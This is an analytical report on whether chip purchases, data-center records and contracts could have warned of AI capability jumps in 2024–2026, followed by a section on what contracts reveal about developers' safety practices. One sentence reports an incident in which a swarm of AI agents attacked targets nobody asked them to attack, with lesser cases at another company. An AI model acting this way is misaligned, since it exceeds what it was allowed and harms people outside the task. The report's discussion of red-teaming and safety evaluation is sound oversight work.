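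Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to new reasoning methods that made post-training more effective. Developers had traditionally used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. With the new methods, a developer could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. For example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training would perform about as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind. The saving is uncertain and varies by benchmark.

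OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But larger models run more slowly, which makes each round of reinforcement learning longer and each experiment more expensive. OpenAI also needed time to create suitable practice tasks, and it was under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result in August 2025.

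An analyst watching OpenAI's purchases would have seen them grow, with no sign that the final training run had shrunk. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, because it needed more experiments to make the new methods work.

GPT-4.5 shows the opposite error. Someone who found the Arizona cluster in 2024 and estimated its capacity correctly would have had good reason to expect a much stronger model. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's index, against o3's 149. According to Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

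Epoch AI expected the decline in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate at the time, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would soon make up most of the compute in a training run, and further growth would again require larger runs overall. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

### What is known about the models of 2026

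Developers of closed models have published little about training compute since early 2025, so a statement from Anthropic in December 2026 was unusually informative. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less. The models below 10^26 FLOP include some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the figure also covers reinforcement learning.

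A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 22,000 H100s for 90 days at 30 percent utilization with 8-bit numbers, or about 43,000 with 16-bit numbers. That is 2 to 4 percent of the capacity Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. An analyst who assumed Anthropic would put a quarter of its chips into one 90-day run would have predicted about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, at least 14 times as much as most of its models used.

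McCandlish said "most", so the largest models may have used more. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took around 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but he was inferring this from outside and had just lowered his estimates for other Claude models. McCandlish's statement also casts doubt on an older extrapolation by Epoch AI, which projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Epoch AI had identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first such model in its data. Some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 evidently used less compute than Grok-3, so their advantage must have come from better methods and data.

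OpenAI disclosed its pretraining loss instead of its compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record since GPT-3.5 and proposes that developers use pretraining loss to compare progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. The paper was written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

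OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so its growth doesn't obviously explain why the change came when it did. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problems and applied the research it had accumulated to capacity it already had. gw presents this as the explanation that alternatives must improve on, not as an established fact. If it is right, the chips were necessary for the advance, but their arrival didn't determine when it happened.

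The leading companies' models also seem to have started improving faster at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) argues that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024 and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and suggests that both changes reflect the adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. The data on individual companies is sparse, but if one method reached two leading developers a year apart, an analyst needs to know which developers have mastered which methods, and chip orders don't show that.

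### From the sale of a chip to the release of a model

Even a correct prediction of a model's capability needs a date to serve as a warning. Chips typically start working one to two quarters after they are sold, but this delay can change. CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. The training run then adds 60 to 180 days.

The developer then has to refine, test and release the model. Denain and Wu match compute spending with models released a quarter later. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 finished training in September 2024, about five months before its release. Adding three to five months for this stage gives a total of roughly 8 to 17 months from chip sale to release, provided the developer starts training as soon as the chips work.

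Suppose a permit and several images suggest that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents will open in July 2027, give or take three months. With the same training and release times, the model could appear any time from September 2027 to September 2028. The ECI trend rises 14 points over that year, four times the threshold for a capability jump. A model that would be well ahead of the trend if released in September 2027 could be behind it if released a year later.

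Larger projects usually give more notice, because they run into slower constraints. Epoch AI estimated how long each takes, counting from the developer's plan to the model's deployment:

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
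| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI summarizes this as about one extra year for each tenfold increase in scale. Outsiders get less warning than the table suggests, because the first public record appears after the plan is made. Exceptional projects can also be much faster. SpaceXAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while Epoch AI considers one to two years typical for a site that size.

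The same analysis predicted that longer construction times would soon slow the growth of compute. OpenAI showed little sign of this by 2026, when it planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Many of the projects behind that growth were under way years earlier, so the slowdown may still come.

The table is least helpful for models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, like most of Anthropic's in 2026. Such a run needs only tens of thousands of chips, which a new competitor could buy in about six months. A leading developer already has that many, so it can start the run without buying more.

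### Why a trend is easier to forecast than a jump

The trend is much easier to forecast than individual models. The highest ECI score at any time is the best result among several developers, so one failed or delayed run matters little if a competitor succeeds. Over a few years, compute and algorithmic efficiency also grow so much that errors about individual models become relatively small. An analyst can extrapolate from past scores and use purchasing records to check whether developers will have enough computing capacity to continue the trend.

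A jump is a departure from the trend line, so the causes of steady growth don't help predict it. Compute can explain much of the difference between models released years apart, because by then it has grown many times over. But a three-month lead takes only about 2.7 times the expected effective compute, and both the possible training runs at one site and the efficiency of one company's models vary by much more than that. A new training method can also change the slope of the trend, as reasoning models did in 2024.

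The date is hard to predict for similar reasons. A developer decides when its experiments justify a large run, when to stop training and when to release the result, and it can change any of these decisions without buying anything. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's data included three models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released by early December. The November model was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

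Purchasing records are better for setting an upper limit on the size of a training run than for predicting when a capability will arrive. A developer with only 140,000 H100-equivalents, training with 8-bit numbers at 30 percent utilization, can't complete a run of 10^28 FLOP in 180 days, because that would take more than a million of them. The developer could still build a much stronger model if it found a method that needs a tenth of the compute.

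## How the records performed on recent capability jumps

A fair test on past cases has to exclude anything that became public only after the model's release. This is difficult because Epoch AI opened its data center database in November 2025 and filled in earlier dates afterward. Its figure for a site in 2024 may rest on documents that nobody had gathered at the time.

A developer's large chip purchases before a jump mean little unless developers that didn't produce a jump bought fewer chips. The cases below therefore also include Meta and SpaceXAI, which built some of the world's largest data centers without taking the lead.

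### OpenAI's first reasoning model

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models, on September 12, 2024. This is the clearest capability jump of the period, with o1-mini scoring about four ECI points above the trend line for older models.

OpenAI did not stand out in the records at the time. In Epoch AI's reconstruction, the largest AI data center in August 2024 was Google's site in Papillion, with 80,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 became the largest on September 2, when it reached 100,000. An analyst who expected the jump to come from the company with the largest site would have named SpaceXAI ten days before it happened.

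OpenAI's total capacity was growing fast, which was a good reason to expect stronger models eventually, but nothing in the purchases pointed to a new training method or a September release. Vladimir Nesov, a forum writer who follows training hardware closely, recalls in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that before o1 there was only a "vague expectation" that deliberate reasoning might emerge from larger models. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that models notably larger than the original GPT-4, with full use of other current techniques, appeared only in late 2025, after o1.

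The press gave better warning than the records. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on reasoning under the code name Strawberry. The report gave no release date or expected score, so it wasn't a usable warning by itself, but it identified the developer and the kind of method two months before the release.

### DeepSeek's R1

R1 roughly matched o1 instead of beating it, so it was not a capability jump under the working definition. It was a surprise because a Chinese company with far fewer chips had caught up within about four months of o1-preview.

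Ranking developers by computing capacity would have put DeepSeek well behind OpenAI and made R1 look less likely. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including slower versions made for the Chinese market. OpenAI had between 384,000 and 506,000 H100-equivalents.

DeepSeek reported on December 26, 2024, in its technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1, that training V3 had taken 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. That is 57 days on a cluster small enough to escape notice. In September 2025 DeepSeek disclosed in *Nature* that the additional training for R1 had taken about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5 percent as much, which no outsider could have detected from a company's purchases.

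Anyone following DeepSeek's releases had more notice. On November 20, 2024, two months before R1, the company released a preview called R1-Lite and reported math scores similar to o1-preview's. Again, the warning did not come from a purchase.

### What was visible before Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organizations for securing their software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the first internal use to February 24, six weeks earlier. The earlier date is the relevant one for any danger inside the company.

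This time the records pointed toward the right developer. Amazon built a data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, and by Epoch AI's estimates it became the largest in the world in June 2025, with 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lost that position in October and regained it on December 23 with 470,000. At 30 percent utilization and 8-bit precision, 300,000 H100-equivalents could deliver about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Nesov estimates that the largest training runs of 2024 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

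When Epoch AI opened its database in November 2025, an analyst could have used it to forecast that Anthropic would have a much larger model in the first half of 2026. The forecast would have come about three months before the model's first internal use and five months before its announcement. An analyst who bought satellite images in June 2025 could have made the same forecast eight months before the internal use.

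Purchasing records performed better on Mythos Preview than on any other advance here, but the result is still weak. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, which OpenAI uses, held the record from October to December, so the same reasoning would have predicted a jump from OpenAI. Meta's Prometheus site took the record on February 27, three days after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview. Outsiders also don't know whether Anthropic trained the model in New Carlisle.

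### A jump, or a company catching up?

Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend through the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to the later system card for Claude Opus 4.7. The trend rises 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it.

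Anthropic also tested whether its progress had sped up. It split the history of its models' scores at an earlier model, fitted a line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Three splits gave ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The latest split leaves only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to define the later slope, so a small error in either score changes the ratio a lot. Mythos Preview's score was especially uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

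The larger problem is that this trend contains only Anthropic's models. If a company falls behind its competitors and then catches up, its own trend will show a jump even though the frontier has hardly moved. *How good is Mythos?* therefore used published benchmark results to estimate Mythos Preview's score on the public ECI, where it can be compared with other companies' models. The estimate was 160.4 with Epoch AI's usual benchmarks and 161.5 with a selection the author considered better. Those scores put the model one to two months ahead of the trend for all developers, with an uncertainty range from one month behind to 4.5 months ahead.

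A lead of one to two months is about one to two ECI points, well short of the 3.5 that the working definition requires. Part of that lead may exist only because Mythos Preview is dated from its announcement, while the other models on the trend are dated from their public release.

The evidence for a jump is stronger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. *How good is Mythos?* had put both models within about a month and a half of the trend, with GPT-5.5 slightly ahead of Mythos Preview.

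Epoch AI gives two convincing reasons for the disagreement. Some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one partners received in April. The two models also scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, so those tests couldn't distinguish them. Harder tests released later, such as ExploitGym, showed a wide gap.

The seven-month lead is mainly in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known flaw. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organizations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic's program for them included up to $100 million in credits, so they were also searching much harder. In curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

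Mythos Preview was probably a jump in cybersecurity and over Anthropic's earlier models, but not on the public index. Purchasing records could not have shown that the jump would be in cybersecurity, because the same chips can train a model for any field.

### Size or method

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers four explanations for the Mythos result: (1) it could be a fluke or a case of catching up, (2) Anthropic could have done an unusually large training run, (3) models might be learning general skills that speed up later progress, or (4) AI might already be making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd finds the first two most plausible. The evidence for a large run is that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large.

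A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Anthropic designed the model to run on Google's TPU v7 chips, which can hold far larger models than most earlier hardware. The commenter suggests the model has about 10 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). If that is right, Anthropic's contract for TPUs was a better clue to the model's size than the Amazon site in Indiana.

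After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic instead attributed the gains it could identify to human research in which AI played little part. It considered the details too sensitive to publish but gave outside reviewers more information. This explanation fits the low training compute that the company later reported for most of its 2026 models. However, Mythos Preview could be one of the exceptions, and a larger model can also use better methods.

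Opus 4.7 is weak evidence that Mythos Preview's jump came from its size rather than from a new method. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and it was only one point above the company's trend. A new method should help smaller models too, though Anthropic may not have had time to apply it to Opus 4.7.

The November 2025 forecast deserves more credit if the model was unusually large, because the records were then evidence of what caused the gains. If the gains came from better methods, the forecast was right about the company mostly by luck.

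### Claude Fable 5.2

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, beat the previous ECI record by five points. The model's exact lead over the trend is uncertain because the index uses a new scoring method, but it probably clears the threshold for a capability jump. Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is "just one data point".

There is little sign that the advance came from a larger model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper to use than Fable 5.1 and up to 30 percent faster, according to Anthropic. This evidence is only suggestive, because newer chips or a thinner profit margin could also explain the lower price.

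In June 2026 an analyst could already see how much capacity each developer was due to gain by November. The table starts from Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 and adds the growth Epoch AI had observed or projected at the sites it tracks. All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | End of 2025 | Added by early November 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2.1-fold |
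| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.57 | 1.9-fold |
| Meta | 1.00 | 1.2–1.5 | 2.2- to 2.5-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | At most 0.54 | At most 1.8-fold |

These sums are rough. They include shared sites in full, except for Colossus 2, which is assigned entirely to SpaceXAI, and they omit whatever Epoch AI doesn't track, including much of Anthropic's TPU capacity. Meta's range is wide because Prometheus was adding capacity around the turn of the year. SpaceXAI's figure excludes Colossus 1, which the company rented to Anthropic, and is an upper limit because SpaceX also rents out part of Colossus 2.

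Even with better data, growth rates this close together would not have singled out Anthropic. If anything, they pointed to Meta. In June, an analyst could reasonably have forecast that several developers would have much stronger models by the end of the year. That would have been correct, with about five months of lead time, but extrapolating the ordinary trend would have given the same forecast.

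OpenAI also caught up quickly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes those two models as the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Hong tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Large purchases without a lead

Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest case in which a real purchase would have produced a false alarm. In January 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. In October, he told investors that Meta was training Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips supply 216 million chip-hours, enough for one of the largest training runs anyone had attempted.

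Meta released the first two Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, five months after Zuckerberg's remark to investors. Their model card lists 7.38 million chip-hours for the two combined, which the cluster could supply in about three days. Meta also announced a far larger model, Behemoth, but postponed it. The released models didn't rival the leading models, and within months Meta reorganized its AI work under a new unit.

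Meta's next round of spending had not given it the lead in capability by late 2026 either, although its Prometheus site set the record for the largest data center in February and again in May. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks included in Epoch AI's cyber index, Meta's Muse Spark scored zero, while Mythos Preview scored 29.2 percent. Meta probably trained Muse Spark before most of Prometheus was running, so a model trained on the full site could still do better.

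The evidence from SpaceXAI is more mixed. Colossus 1 started operating in September 2024, and the company released Grok-3 five and a half months later. An analyst who saw the site could have correctly predicted an unusually large training run. Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it was not a capability jump under the working definition.

In November 2026 SpaceX's Colossus 2 was the largest AI data center in the world. Yet on November 10 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 ranked below Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released on November 9. Musk predicted that the next model, Grok 5, would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

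It is too early to count Colossus 2 as a complete failure. The site reached its full size only in July, so at the usual pace of training and release, a model trained on the whole site would be due between December 2026 and June 2027. However, Colossus 2 already had 280,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, almost as many as New Carlisle had when it first took the record.

New records for the largest data center are also too frequent to serve as a warning. Epoch AI lists nine between August 2024 and May 2026, at sites used by five developers. The longest gap between records was five and a half months. Since practically every half-year has a new record whether or not a capability jump is coming, the likelihood ratio of a new record is close to one.

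### Forecasts made in advance

The forecasts discussed so far were all reconstructed after the outcomes were known. Nesov's posts are a better test because he wrote them beforehand and based them on chips, sites and power.

| Forecast | Written | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Abilene site will have 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026 | 2025 | Close: Epoch AI projected 400,000 for November |
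| That is enough to train a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 2025 | Plausible as a limit, but no known model comes close |
| SpaceXAI might offer Grok 5, with 6 trillion parameters, from early 2026 | Late 2025 | Too early: Musk was still promising it in November |
| Google and Anthropic could have models with tens of trillions of parameters around the end of 2026 | Late 2025 | Unconfirmed, and probably too high for Anthropic |
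| OpenAI will catch up in model size for a time during 2026 | Late 2025 | Sizes are secret, but OpenAI did draw level on the ECI |

Nesov's post forecasting larger models from Google and Anthropic came closest to an advance warning of Mythos. Nesov reasoned that both companies would have about a gigawatt of TPU v7 chips in 2026, which could run models roughly ten times larger than those of late 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about four months after the post, but about eight months before Nesov expected the larger models. The post also didn't single out Anthropic, and it gave no benchmark score or probability, so an official who read it would not have known what to prepare for.

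Nesov generally did well at predicting hardware and worse at predicting what developers would do with it. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) estimated the training compute of Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. After Anthropic's statement in December, he guessed about 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. He is a careful observer and had good hardware data, but he had not seen the need for this more than fourfold revision earlier.

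These scores are a weak basis for judging Nesov, who describes most of his ideas as "exploratory engineering rather than forecasting". He was often asking what the hardware would make possible. He also didn't state probabilities, so we can't check whether he was too confident.

Forecasts of capability over the same period tended instead to be too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

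Todd's own forecasts were far too low on two benchmarks. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On a test of difficult programming problems, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. He did better on the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October.

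Todd thinks many of his forecasts were too low because he wasn't sure the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old rate and the new one. He would have done better by extending the new trend. Purchasing records therefore need to improve on trend extrapolation to be useful for early warning. In these cases they rarely did, except perhaps for Mythos Preview.

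Few of the forecasts Todd reviewed relied on purchases, so his results don't show whether purchasing records would have helped. They suggest that an analyst who has been overestimating training compute shouldn't lower capability forecasts to match.

### Results across the cases

| Case | Records visible beforehand | Implied forecast | Outcome | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | Largest single sites at Google and SpaceXAI | No jump from OpenAI | Jump | None |
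| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Far fewer chips than OpenAI | DeepSeek well behind | Roughly matched o1 | None |
| Grok-3, February 2025 | Colossus 1 | Unusually large training run | Correct, but no jump | 5.5 months |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Cluster of over 100,000 H100s | A leading model from Meta | No lead | False alarm after 5 months |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | New Carlisle, the largest site | Much larger Anthropic model in early 2026 | Jump on cyber tasks and Anthropic's own trend, probably not on the public ECI | 3 months to internal use, 5 to announcement |
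| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Similar growth at several developers | Stronger models from all of them | Anthropic set the record | 5 months for the general advance, none for the jump |
| Grok 4.8, November 2026 | Colossus 2, the largest site | SpaceXAI in the lead | Behind Claude Opus 5.5 | False alarm 4 months after full size, or too early to judge |

Of the four advances, only Mythos Preview counts as a partial success for purchasing records. If it is scored as a hit, the method caught one of four, and the standard 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 1 to 81 percent; if it is scored as a miss, the interval is 0 to 60 percent. Four cases are therefore too few to tell whether the method misses nearly every jump or catches more than half of them.

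Even those intervals understate the uncertainty, because they treat the cases as a random and independent sample. All of the cases are famous, and two of the four advances came from the same company in the same year. R1 wasn't a jump under the working definition, and Mythos Preview probably wasn't one on the public index. That leaves o1 and Fable 5.2, and the records would not have pointed to the developer in either case.

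## What contracts reveal about safety practices

Purchasing and contracting records rarely pointed to the developer behind the next advance, but an analyst might still use them to judge how carefully each developer handles safety. The records cover only practices that require contracts, such as hiring outside testers or protecting a data center against spies. They would not show that a company had moved its own researchers to safety work or waited before training a model.

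| Safety practice | Does it need a purchase? | Where outsiders might learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by an outside organization | Usually, though some evaluators work unpaid | Announcements, evaluators' reports |
| Testing by a government | Only if the government hires contractors | Award notices, public agreements |
| Protecting models from theft | Yes, for equipment and consultants | Building features, company statements |
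| Limits on customers' use | No, but sales contracts may contain them | Published policies, court cases |
| Safety research by staff | No, beyond salaries and chips the company already has | Research papers, company statements |
| Delaying a training run or release | No | Company statements |

### Government contracts for safety testing

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, sought contractors through a €9.08 million tender. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, five of the tender's six lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks. Bids were due by August 25, 2025 (BABL AI, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, 2025). In February 2026, the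 nonprofit FAR.AI announced that a group it leads had won the CBRN lot (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Over three years, the group will model the risks, develop tests, and attack AI models to find their weaknesses (red-teaming).

The award shows that the AI Office is paying for the means to test models, but not that any developer has made a model safer. Outsiders may never see the tests, since the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls for evaluation tools that are private to the Commission. This is reasonable because developers could train their models to pass a published test. The tender also contains little information about the office's staff. The public learned from a reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported by Agence Europe, that 40 of the office's 140 employees work on AI safety.

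The UK's AI Security Institute, whose mission is to minimize surprise from rapid AI advances, has left more records:

| What the institute bought | Value | Start or signing | Notice published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluation and advice on safeguards | £293,151 | February 1, 2024 | February 9, 2024 |
| Red-teaming by human experts | £160,750 | February 9, 2024 | February 15, 2024 |
| Running a fund for outside evaluations | £2.3 million | October 21, 2024 | October 9, 2025 |
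| Threat models for AI safeguards | £298,630 | November 11, 2024 | November 13, 2024 |
| Research and tests on cyber and autonomous capabilities | £5 million | July 1, 2025 | July 3, 2025 |

All five notices came too late to warn of the work. The cyber evaluation contract was awarded without competition, according to the government register Contracts Finder (2024), so there was no earlier tender. The notice for the evaluation fund, on Contracts Finder (2025), is dated six months after the contract ended.

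The largest contract went to Rethink Priorities UK, a research organization. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), a notice from the department that runs the institute, lists 18 bids but no public call for them. It names no model or developer, so the contract is evidence that the institute was paying for tests, but not that a particular company had let anyone test its models.

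In the United States, the more informative documents are agreements with no visible purchase. On May 5, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

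This is better evidence about developers than the British notices, because it identifies the companies and the kind of access they give. But NIST doesn't report what the tests found or whether any developer held back a model as a result, and it mentions no payment. CAISI does pay specialists, including SecureBio (2026), a member of FAR.AI's group that had earlier won a CAISI award for biological evaluations. A search of spending records could therefore find SecureBio and miss the developers whose models CAISI tests.

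### Paid and unpaid evaluators

In 2026 Anthropic made two very different arrangements with outside evaluators. One is with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will red-team models, test safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developer intends. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on September 18, says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

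The billions are an expectation rather than a fee, and half would come from Accenture itself. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, although it would prefer pooled or government money. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The contract therefore shows both a conflict of interest and an effort to get outside scrutiny. Faculty was the supplier in DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), the contract for threat models, which offers some reassurance about competence.

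Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace. An analyst who ranked evaluations by cost would have put Accenture's first and probably missed METR's, because METR took no fee.

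Yet METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) included a finding that was awkward for Anthropic. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A contract would have shown that someone had agreed to do a review, but not what the review found.

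Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR published the disagreement over the threshold seven weeks later, which suggests that it is more independent than Gyges allows but doesn't resolve the objection about authority.

### The Pentagon dispute and limits on use

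Contract terms can reveal which uses a developer refuses to allow. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Anthropic's model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems. An appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

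Anthropic held to its terms at the risk of losing a very large customer, which makes those terms more credible than a statement of principles. But they cover only how its models are used, not how the company trains them, what tests it runs or how well it guards against theft. A developer that sells its model for any lawful purpose could have tested it more thoroughly than one that bans military uses.

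Contract clauses about weapons or surveillance would not have prevented some safety incidents at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, discussed an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

The dispute can also mislead an analyst who only counts contracts. If Anthropic's name disappears from military award notices, the likely reason is this dispute, not a fault in its safety testing. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation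 for the company's speech.

### A decision to wait

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed a training run for safety reasons. The company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the model's learned parameters. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

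Purchases alone would not have revealed these safety practices. Anthropic owes SpaceX the same monthly fee however it uses the rented chips. The company needed no supplier to move more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment, as *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported. It will also need none to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones, a plan described in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

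Because of this delay, an analyst who predicted the date of Anthropic's next model from the company's chips alone would expect it at least six weeks too early. The ECI trend rises about 1.6 points in six weeks, almost half the threshold for a capability jump.

Outsiders can't easily check the announcement. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would now use its chips to refine them, as it might have done anyway. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic had a strong unreleased model in November. Power use at its data centers wouldn't settle the question, because refining a model also keeps chips busy. Another commenter thought that an employee would expose a fake pause.

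In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. Evaluators with access to training logs and staff could verify a pause far better than anyone who sees only purchasing and contracting records.

Even a genuine delay may not reduce risk much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

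### Security in equipment orders and buildings

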